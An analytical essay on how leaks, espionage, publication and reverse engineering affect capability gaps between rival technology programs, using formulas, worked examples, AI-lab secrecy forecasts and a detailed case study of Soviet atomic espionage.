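# Do leaks and espionage narrow or widen capability gaps between rival technology programs?

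## Capability gaps and the ways know-how reaches a rival

When two states or companies pursue the same technology, one is usually ahead. The capability gap is the difference between what their programs can do at a given moment. The program that is behind can get know-how openly, when the leader publishes or sells it, or by covert transfer, which means getting it without the owner's consent through espionage, leaks or theft. Governments have worried about covert transfer in atomic weapons, jet engines, computers and now artificial intelligence, usually because they assume it erodes the leader's advantage.

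Some programs that stole on a large scale stayed far behind, even though a stolen design spares the follower dead ends and part of the cost of research. Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, describes one such program in *The Farewell Dossier*. In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up a KGB unit, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. Papers that a KGB colonel passed to French intelligence in 1981 showed that its officers had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for. Soviet computing and microelectronics trailed Western standards by more than a decade when the effort began. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, later put the lag at 15 years. Both figures are rough, but they don't suggest that the lag shrank.

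The spying may still have helped, since the lag might have grown further without it. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated its effect on East Germany's total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used. They found that without espionage, East Germany's productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Even with the spying, West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's, according to a summary of an earlier version of the study by ITIF (2020), an American think tank. Theft can therefore make a gap narrower than it would have been and still leave it very wide.

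### Performance gaps and time lags

There are two common ways to measure a capability gap, and they can move in different directions. The performance gap is the difference in output or quality at one date, such as engine thrust, chip density or a test score. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has today. Suppose the leader's performance doubles every two years and the follower travels the same path four years later:

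| Year | Leader | Follower | Performance gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 4 years |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 4 years |
| 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 4 years |

The performance gap grows sixteenfold in eight years while the time lag stays fixed. If the leader's progress nearly stopped, the follower could remain four years behind, but the performance gap would almost disappear.

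Suppose the follower steals a design in year 8 that lifts it at once from 400 to 800, and it stays two years behind from then on. By year 12 the leader is at 6,400 and the follower at 3,200. The time lag has halved to two years, but the performance gap has grown from 1,200 just before the theft to 3,200. Without the theft, the gap would have been 4,800. The same example can therefore be used to argue that espionage narrows gaps or that it doesn't, so a claim about a gap needs to specify both a measure and a point of comparison.

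### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity is a sudden advance well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to size one, in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts is a research group, and it collected historical cases to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. The calculation is short:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

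If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier growth was exponential, the researchers count how long it would have had to continue to reach the new level. They call a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large, and they add "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out.

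Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten years' progress or more. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced large and robust jumps. These rates are high because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that about 4 technologies in 50 would show a large and robust discontinuity, and says that even this is probably too many.

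Some jumps have gradual causes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the ocean until they could fly far enough, and by then they were far faster than ships. A follower that lacks a single component could be in a similar position, so a small theft could let it use much of the progress it had already made.

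By copying the leader's machine, a follower can sharply raise its own level without advancing the world frontier, the best that anyone can do. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* tracks the frontier, using the best known result at each date. The same method can measure the follower's jump in years of progress if it is applied to the follower's own history. In the example above, the theft took the follower from 400 to 800. At a doubling every two years, that is two years of progress, well below the ten-year threshold. In a technology that improved by 1 percent a year, the same doubling would be worth about 70 years. When leader and follower have been improving at the same rate, copying can never give the follower a jump larger than its time lag.

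This scale can't measure a first success. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves out cases in which a measure goes from zero to a positive number, because they would count as infinitely many years of progress. For a country's first working bomb, it is more useful to ask how much earlier it arrived than it otherwise would have.

Observers' beliefs about a rival's capabilities can also jump, even when the capabilities themselves do not. By 1981 Directorate T had been at work for eleven years, and a few American officials who suspected a coordinated effort had failed to persuade the people who set intelligence priorities. Weiss recalls that when the documents arrived, technology transfer became a top priority overnight. Observers can also overestimate a rival. The United States built its atomic bomb in the belief that it was racing Germany, but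 Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that only one side was racing. Secrecy makes both mistakes easier. If a program advances at the ordinary pace for ten years in secret and then reveals everything in a day, outsiders will see a leap, but there is no discontinuity under the AI Impacts formula, which subtracts the ten years.

### What the recipient has to know already

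How much a theft helps the follower depends on the kind of knowledge stolen. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as drawings, formulas, code or a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, under which tacit knowledge "cannot effectively be stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means". Someone who has it must show the newcomer, or the newcomer has to work it out again.

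Hands-on experience can matter a great deal even when nobody is hiding anything. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Dennis recounts that early builders elsewhere still often could not get one to work without one of Lawrence's students, and that Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure of success. Similarly, the second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore, had access to all the written knowledge of the first, at Los Alamos, but its first two bomb tests failed. Livermore's designers were also trying new materials and techniques, so inexperience only partly explains the failures.

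The line between the two kinds of knowledge moves over time. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons program, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early.

Recipients also differ in how well they can use what they obtain. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it. They traced this ability mainly to what the firm already knows, much as students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. For a national program, absorptive capacity must also include the industry and materials needed to act on what its experts have understood.

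Firms build up much of this capacity as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing, so a program cannot simply acquire it when stolen documents arrive. The capacity also has to be spread across the organization. Cohen and Levinthal argue that one well-informed gatekeeper is not enough if the colleagues who receive the information lack the background to use it, and that a central gatekeeper works badly when technology is changing fast and nobody can tell where in the organization a piece of information will be useful. An intelligence service that shows its material only to a few cleared specialists is likely to have this problem.

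The East German results fit the idea, since Glitz and Meyersson found the largest gains from espionage in industries that were already close to the West German level. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so much more complex that imitation is now harder than it used to be, even with cyber espionage and global trade in components. This contradicts many international relations theorists, who had assumed that latecomers catch up cheaply by borrowing from the leader. Their evidence is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. Both cases involve some of the most complex military engineering, so they don't show whether the same is true of simpler technologies, or of ones that consist largely of code.

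### Comparing the channels

Open publication is the release of know-how to everyone at the same time. Reverse engineering means working out how a product is designed and made by studying the product. These and the other main channels differ in who receives the knowledge, how complete it is and how far the recipient can rely on it:

| Channel | Who receives it | What arrives | Can the recipient trust it? |
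|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | Principles and results, often without workshop detail | Usually: other groups can check it |
| Leak | One rival or the whole world, depending on the leaker | Whatever the leaker had access to | Uncertain: the source may be unknown |
| Espionage | One rival | Documents and samples, with little tacit knowledge | Only after testing: the owner may have planted it |
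| Reverse engineering | Anyone who obtains the product | The design, with clues to how it was made | Mostly: a working product proves the design works |
| Hired staff | The new employer | Skill and judgement, within one person's experience | Mostly: the employer can ask questions and watch |
| Licensed sale | The buyer | What the seller agrees to hand over, sometimes with training | Usually: the seller has a contract to honor |

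Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies in 130 lines of business to rate the effectiveness of lawful ways to learn about a competitor's technology, on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, a firm's own independent research scored highest at 5.0, followed by reverse engineering at 4.8 and licensing at 4.6. Hiring the innovator's researchers and reading publications or attending technical meetings both scored about 4.1. For new manufacturing processes, reverse engineering scored only 4.1, presumably because a finished product reveals more about its design than about how it was made. The high score for independent research makes sense in terms of absorptive capacity, since firms that do their own research are better able to understand a rival's.

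In most of these industries, respondents typically said that duplicating a major unpatented innovation took one to three years, and the most common estimate of the cost was between 51 and 75 percent of what the innovator had spent on research. Respondents usually thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. These companies were judging competitors in their own industry, so a follower with a weaker industrial base would probably do worse. The survey included no questions about espionage.

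Von Hippel (1988) observed in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the specialized know-how engineers need is not published anywhere, and that they often get it by talking to other specialists, including engineers at competing firms. Published work also takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure the delay and found that scientific findings took 3.3 years to spread between American firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology.

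States that build nuclear weapons have seldom relied on hiring experts to supply missing tacit knowledge. Carrigan found that they almost never recruit foreigners for significant work. Instead, they send their own scientists to foreign laboratories and bring them home. A licensed sale can also include teaching, though the seller decides how much. In 1974 the United States moderately raised the power of the computers that its companies could sell to communist countries but restricted sales of the technology behind them, so that buyers would get the machines without learning how to make them.

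A particular weakness of espionage is that the recipient can't fully trust what it steals. In 1982 Weiss, who had the KGB's list of unmet requests, proposed that the CIA supply the items itself, altered so that they would look genuine but fail later. By his account, flawed chips got into Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He calls the operation a great success, though he may be biased because it was his idea. His reasoning holds up either way. He argued that if the Soviets had learned of the scheme, they would have begun to doubt everything they had stolen, including the genuine documents. A recipient can protect itself by testing what it receives, but testing takes time and requires the expertise it was trying to do without.

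But espionage has an advantage over publication, because the leader may not know it has happened. A laboratory that publishes a method can assume that its rivals have read the paper and plan accordingly. After an undetected theft, only one rival has the method, and the leader keeps planning as if no rival had it. When American officials drew up their 1974 computer export rules, they did not know that Directorate T was already collecting technology that the rules barred from export.

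## How secret transfer can narrow a gap, widen it or reverse it

How much a rival gains from a theft depends partly on how much the leader was keeping secret. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world, and set out a simple model of programs that can share their ideas or hoard them. Skeptics expected progress to spread between projects through trade and theft, and argued that no single project could out-invent the rest of the world combined.

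In the model, each project finds ideas at its own rate. It can publish an idea, so that every project can use it, or hoard it. A project can use its own hoard and everything that anyone has published, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the others are finding far more in total. If it also finds ideas slightly faster than the second-placed project, it pulls away, and it does so faster still if each idea makes the next one easier to find.

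Secret ideas can still get out through leaks, spies, or products that are easy to copy. Kokotajlo imagined a leading AI project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months in these ways. He also supposed that progress by then would be ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so six months would hold as much progress as 5 to 50 years of that period. (He wrote 15 to 150 years, which doesn't match his multiplier.) On these assumptions, the leader could lose half its lead time and still have an enormous performance advantage.

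*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains a mistake Kokotajlo later found in his argument. He had confused a lead counted in ideas, which is a performance gap, with a lead in clock time, which is a time lag. If every project hoards everything, only the lead in ideas grows. He compared the two projects to identical cars that accelerate up a highway ramp three seconds apart and are still three seconds apart when they reach the highway.

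The time lag shrinks if most progress is public. Suppose the leader produces only 10 percent of its ideas itself and takes the rest from published work. In the car analogy, published work is a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks greatly in time. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while research sped up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He accepted that this overturned his main argument, though he thought a company that did 30 percent of the important research itself might still get far enough ahead.

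How much the correction matters depends on which measure determines power. When a reader suggested that the lead in ideas might determine it, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and admitted that his model was crude. If the reader was right, a leader could become more dominant while its time lead stayed the same.

### Whether leaks speed up along with research

The 2019 argument also depended on leaks and successful spying becoming only a little more common as research accelerated. Kokotajlo expected this because the same kinds of people would still be working in the same kinds of institutions, on much the same computer networks. He gave less weight to Britain's failure to keep its early industrial technology at home, because he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. He wasn't very confident, since new AI tools could make spying either easier or harder.

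A study for the research organization RAND gives some support to his view that leaks depend on people. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked experts how unpublished AI methods might get out. The experts rated spying through people and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. There are unlikely to be ten times as many careless conversations just because there is ten times as much research.

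But each leak could be worth more to a rival. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, judged a company's secrecy by whether an attacker could steal one of its ten most important kilobytes of text from the past month. He estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to such material and could probably reproduce it from memory. If a month's research produces ten times as much progress, a kilobyte of its best ideas is more valuable, and one of these employees could give a rival much more help without leaking more often.

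Faster research could also leave a thief less time to learn how to use what it stole, unless AI tools speed up the learning too. In the discussion under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo still expected slow-growing leaks to help the leader, but he no longer knew whether they would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead, measured in time.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas and the follower has 80, and both stocks grow continuously at 50 percent a year. When both grow at the same rate,

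time lag = ln(leader's ideas ÷ follower's ideas) ÷ growth rate

which gives 0.2231 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.45 years. After four years the leader has 739 ideas and the follower 591. The performance gap has grown from 20 ideas to 148, but the time lag is unchanged because the ratio is unchanged.

Published work that both sides get, the wind in the car analogy, greatly changes these figures. Suppose the leader still grows at 50 percent a year, but nine-tenths of its new ideas come from this shared work, and each side's own research adds 5 percent a year. After four years the performance gap is only about 24 ideas, and the time lag is less than four weeks.

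The table compares several kinds of transfer, again for the case where both sides hoard. Steps are in years of progress at the follower's earlier rate.

| What happens by year 4 | Leader | Follower | Time lag | Step in the follower's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 739 | 591 | 0.45 years | None |
| Follower steals half the difference | 739 | 665 | 0.21 years | 0.24 years |
| Leader has always published after three months | 739 | 652 | 0.25 years | None |
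| Follower has 100 ideas the leader lacks, and steals everything | 739 | 839 | Follower leads by 0.25 years | 0.70 years |
| Leader steals those 100 ideas instead | 839 | 591 | 0.70 years | None |

A follower that steals half the difference gains nearly three months of progress in a day. That is a real step, but far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and it doesn't move the world frontier.

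If the leader publishes each idea three months after finding it, the follower is never more than three months behind. New ideas reach the follower steadily, so its curve has no step. A spy who reported every idea with the same delay would have the same effect. A leader that suddenly began to publish, however, would cause a step by releasing its backlog. Steps therefore come from many ideas arriving at once, whether or not the owner agreed to share them. Secrecy still makes steps more likely, because unshared ideas pile up until a single theft can release them.

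Publication may also pass on less than the example assumes. Kokotajlo's team now wants AI developers to publish nearly all of their research. In the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, the team's rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders with near-total publication, and 14 percent with the strictest secrecy. Part of the shortfall arises because some progress consists of very large datasets, which are harder to pass on than a new design. The team's members say they are not security experts.

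### Catch-up and overtaking

A steady flow of ideas helps less as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled this with a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers every way that it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the performance gap each month. If the leader stops, and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

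catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

where G is the performance gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research.

In Gan's fuller version, in which research accelerates, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because diffusion helps less over time. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. The six-month and 12-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 81 percent follows from them, so these figures don't measure how much any real program learns from its rival.

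In Gan's model, diffusion alone can never put the follower ahead, because it stops when the two are level. The follower overtakes only if its own research advances faster than the leader does. This result depends on measuring capability on a single scale, so that the leader knows everything the follower knows and more.

Real programs often know different things. Suppose the follower has 591 ideas, 100 of which are unknown to the leader. The two programs then share 491 ideas, and the leader has 248 that the follower lacks. If the follower steals all 248, it leapfrogs the leader with 839 ideas, 100 more than the leader has. The theft moves the follower forward by 0.70 years, which is more than its original lag, so the world frontier advances too. A follower with no ideas unknown to the leader could only catch up by copying. To leapfrog, the follower must first do original work, and it must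 also make the two sets of ideas work together.

By the same reasoning, espionage can widen a gap. If the leader steals the follower's 100 ideas, the performance gap rises from 148 to 248 and the time lag from 0.45 to 0.70 years. But a follower that is far behind may have little worth stealing. Dean assumed that Chinese AI companies would have little reason to guard their methods until they were close to the American frontier, because their discoveries were unlikely to help the leader.

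### When copying displaces research

A theft can also reduce the follower's own research. Engineers decoding a foreign design aren't working on a domestic one, and managers may prefer a foreign design that already works. East German industry is one place to measure this effect.

Suppose that after stealing half the difference, the follower grows at 40 percent a year while the leader stays at 50. The ratio between them widens by about 10 percent a year and returns to its value before the theft in about 1.2 years. By then the time lag is 0.56 years, longer than before the theft, because a follower growing more slowly takes longer to reach the leader's current level. Three years after the theft, the follower has about 2,210 ideas, compared with 2,650 if it had stolen nothing.

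A follower can avoid this by continuing to steal, but then its progress depends on its source. That progress would probably slow sharply if the leader caught the spy, and the slowdown would be worse if the follower's own researchers had fallen out of practice. A short study could easily miss the damage, since the follower is better off in the first year.

### Effects outside the model

If a third program joins the two in the example, starting with 60 ideas and also growing at 50 percent, it has 443 ideas by year 4 and is 0.58 years behind the follower. The follower's theft widens that gap to 0.81 years, although the third program's own research has not slowed. Publication would have helped both the follower and the third program.

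Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls this kind of unequal spread asymmetric proliferation. In the paper, a company withholds a powerful AI model. Well-funded attackers may steal it or imitate it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Small organizations that need the model for defense have fewer options. In the main example, which uses illustrative waiting times, these attackers have a 61 percent chance of getting an equivalent model within a year, and defenders have a 50 percent chance. Commey doesn't conclude that the company should release the model, since release would also help casual attackers who couldn't otherwise get one.

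The example also treats every stolen idea as true, though some may be planted, like the CIA's altered chips. The theft in the example is worth 0.24 years of progress, so the follower gains nothing if checking the stolen ideas occupies its whole program for about twelve weeks. Undetected false information could leave it worse off than if it had stolen nothing.

A leader that discovers a theft may tighten its secrecy. In Dean's forecast, China stays about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights (learned numbers) of the best American model. The American government finds out within a month, and both countries then restrict what their researchers can see. At the leading American company, the number of employees with access to recent secrets falls from about 2,000 to 200, and later to about 100. This forecast is a scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)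 found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

Tightening secrecy after a theft can slow the leader's own research, which could hurt it more than the theft did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strongest protections to change how a company works, with isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. In the worked example, suppose the leader's growth falls from 50 to 45 percent because its researchers can no longer talk freely. A follower that has already reached 665 ideas and still grows at 50 percent would then catch up in about 2.1 years without stealing anything more.

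The leader may instead speed up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reviews economic models of research races and reports that firms are most willing to increase effort when the gap between them is small. In related models that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites, firms that fall behind can become discouraged. A theft that brings a discouraged follower back within reach of the leader could therefore make both work harder, perhaps at the expense of safety. If the leader's growth rose to 60 percent, the old ratio would return in about 1.2 years.

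Requiring companies to publish new algorithms could slow the leader as well as help the follower. According to the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a company that has to share every new algorithm gains little by racing to find one.

### Surprise

A small step can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to an obscure paper, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, transforms society. Suppose a working weapon in the worked example takes 650 ideas. The theft that lifts the follower from 591 ideas to 665 gives it the weapon at once, but only ten weeks sooner than it would have built one anyway. An observer who sees only whether the weapon exists would probably greatly overestimate the theft's effect.

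If the follower hides its progress for a year after the theft, a leader unaware of the theft expects the follower to have about 975 ideas and finds that it has 1,096. The shock is greater if the leader discovers that the follower has overtaken it. Even without theft, outsiders learn about the latest work late, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that an AI company's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

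News of an advance can also change a rival's behavior even if it reveals no method. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, describes how OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has probably made progress, so a rival may speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. A leak that reveals only that a rival has succeeded could therefore narrow a gap, if the follower learns from it where to look.

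### Predictions for the historical cases

These mechanisms leave different evidence in a program's history, but that evidence can be misleading. Programs may steal most when they are falling behind, which would make espionage look harmful even where it helped.

| Mechanism | What a case should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | The time lag falls after the transfer and stays shorter while the follower's own research continues | The lag falls just as much in similar programs that stole nothing |
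| Displacement | The lag falls, then returns to its old length or exceeds it; progress slows when the source is lost | The follower's own research grows after the theft |
| Leapfrogging | The follower passes the leader after combining stolen ideas with original ones | A program that only copies passes a leader that is still advancing |
| Arrival all at once | A single large haul puts a step in the follower's curve, while steady spying and publication do not | Steps are as common after publication as after large thefts |
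| Transfer to one rival | The thief pulls away from third parties | Third parties advance just as fast, perhaps through leaks of their own |
| Surprise | Outsiders' estimates of the follower jump by more than its performance does | Outsiders had already predicted the advance and its date |

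## The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years and six weeks later, on August 29, 1949. Soviet agents had worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian program that built the first bombs, and had passed Moscow the design that the Soviet Union later copied. Historians can now read much of the evidence from both sides, but they still disagree about whether the theft shortened the gap.

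### Open physics and early reports

Nuclear physics was an open science when German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in December 1938. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes what followed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, wondered whether he should publish a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he did. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used the paper's method in a secret memorandum to show that a bomb would need kilograms, not tons, of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper and arrived at a figure of 10 kilograms in 1941, but their work stopped when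 Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June.

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals and noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans and British were secretly working on a bomb, though he learned nothing from the missing papers about how to build one. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

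Moscow already had a better source. In July 1941 the Maud committee of British physicists reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that Britain could have one in two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, obtained the report, and it reached Moscow that October. According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), this was almost as soon as the Americans got it.

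The Soviet leadership did nothing with the material from its British agents for about a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, which might explain the delay by itself, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material seemed too good. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and later put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. When Kurchatov read the Maud report that autumn, he judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

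Even so, the project grew slowly. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people. The bombing of Hiroshima did more to mobilize the Soviet state than almost four years of secret reports had. Two weeks after the bombing, on August 20, 1945, Stalin made building an atomic bomb the country's first priority.

### Why the implosion design was worth having

By then the most valuable material was coming from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined the laboratory in 1944 with the British team. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, separately offered his services to the Soviets that year.

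A nuclear explosion needs a critical mass that stays together long enough for the chain reaction to spread. The simplest design, the gun type used in the Hiroshima bomb, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. But uranium-235 is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium. Plutonium is easier to get, because a reactor can make it from ordinary uranium, but a gun is too slow for it. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which start the chain reaction before the two pieces have fully come together, and the bomb blows itself apart with little effect.

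An implosion bomb surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it from all sides at once. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. A ball that was safely below critical mass then exceeds it. The squeeze must be very even, and a full test uses up plutonium that a new program has spent years making. Copying a design that had already worked, in the July 1945 test and over Nagasaki, therefore removed a large risk. Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

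Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study, so Fuchs's report on spontaneous fission was entirely new to them. It is less clear how much he and Hall told them about the bomb itself. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin said they had supplied only the basic idea of implosion, without dimensions or formulas. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description. In *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein says Fuchs and the others gave the Soviets a reasonably complete understanding of how implosion was meant to work. Holloway and Wellerstein are more convincing, because Soviet engineers could hardly have copied the Nagasaki bomb from a basic idea.

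*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that agreement between two sources gave the Soviets confidence that the FBI had not planted the design. This mattered because the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. If Kurchatov had put the chance that the Americans were feeding him false data at 20 percent for each source, and the two risks were independent, the chance that both designs were false would be only 4 percent. But a second source at the same laboratory gives no protection against an honest mistake shared by everyone there. The 1945 test had ruled out such a mistake in the atomic bomb, while nobody had yet tested the American ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

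Among the other agents, Russell McNutt provided plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May passed on data about a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235, and David Greenglass handed over a piece of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism. George Koval, a trained Soviet military intelligence officer, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and then at the laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the initiator, the device that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes a Russian Defense Ministry newspaper, which reported in 2007 that the first Soviet initiator followed Koval's "recipe". The ministry was then celebrating a posthumous medal for Koval, so the newspaper may have exaggerated his role.

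### What the Smyth Report gave away

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had approved the Smyth Report on the principle that it should contain nothing a well-equipped laboratory couldn't work out in one or two years. Officials thought that citizens in a democracy should know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what tens of thousands of former employees could discuss.

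The report showed how large the effort had been and which methods had worked. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems in separating uranium, and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers they drafted into the project. Groves had protected the most advanced technical secrets, but his critics thought a general outline would save a rival more time than those secrets would. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. The omissions also gave Soviet readers hints about what the Americans wanted to protect.

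The spies filled many of the gaps:

| What the Soviet program needed | Smyth Report | Spies |
|---|---|---|
| An overall plan | The number of plants and the order of the processes | Early British reports that a bomb was feasible |
| Enriched uranium | A general guide to the methods | Technical reports and plans of Oak Ridge |
| Plutonium | Proof that reactors could make it in quantity | Its properties, and data on a reactor |
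| A bomb design | No account of implosion | The implosion design and the reason for it |
| Trained engineers | A textbook that anyone could read | Very little, because few people could see the material |

The last row may explain why Gordin ranks espionage below open sources in his Carnegie Council talk. The Soviets could translate a published book and distribute it widely. Beria let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see the stolen papers, and they had to sign a promise not to share what they read.

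### How Kurchatov used the stolen papers

Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas at meetings and seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary (1995) of Holloway's book. Soviet physicists then did the research themselves. Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition, and some colleagues assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems.

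This arrangement relied on a single gatekeeper, which Cohen and Levinthal would expect to work badly. It probably succeeded because Kurchatov was a first-rate nuclear physicist who advised every part of the program and could see where each document was useful. He also had a fixed target, an American bomb that already existed. The people receiving his hints also had the absorptive capacity to use them. Zeldovich and Khariton, for example, had calculated a critical mass before the spies reported one.

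The Soviets also set up separate teams, some of which employed German scientists, to check the stolen data. All this checking took effort, but it gave Soviet scientists tacit knowledge of their own.

Pyotr Kapitsa, the best-known Soviet physicist, sat on the committee that oversaw the bomb. In late 1945 he complained to Stalin about Beria, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that he also seems to have criticized slavishly following Western ideas. Stalin removed him from his posts. Kapitsa worried that copying would displace original research, but this didn't happen on any large scale. The second Soviet bomb, tested in September 1951, was a Soviet design with a yield of 38 kilotons, well above the first bomb's.

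### How much time the spying saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, roughly six or seven years after the United States. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, cites Holloway's book in putting the time saved at "a year or two". In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) credit Fuchs with saving one or perhaps two years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two. Neither source gives the basis for these figures, so they add little to Holloway's estimate.

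Holloway bases his case on the strength of Soviet physics before the war. He thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb unaided, but more slowly. Their trouble enriching uranium gives his date some support. They produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and he says their first bomb would have been a gun-type one if they had had it earlier. Without implosion, they would have had to wait for that uranium, though they might have put more effort into enrichment if they had known they needed it.

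Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because the Soviets rechecked everything, but he grants that it reduced uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because Soviet scientists redid all the work and most of the labor in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium.

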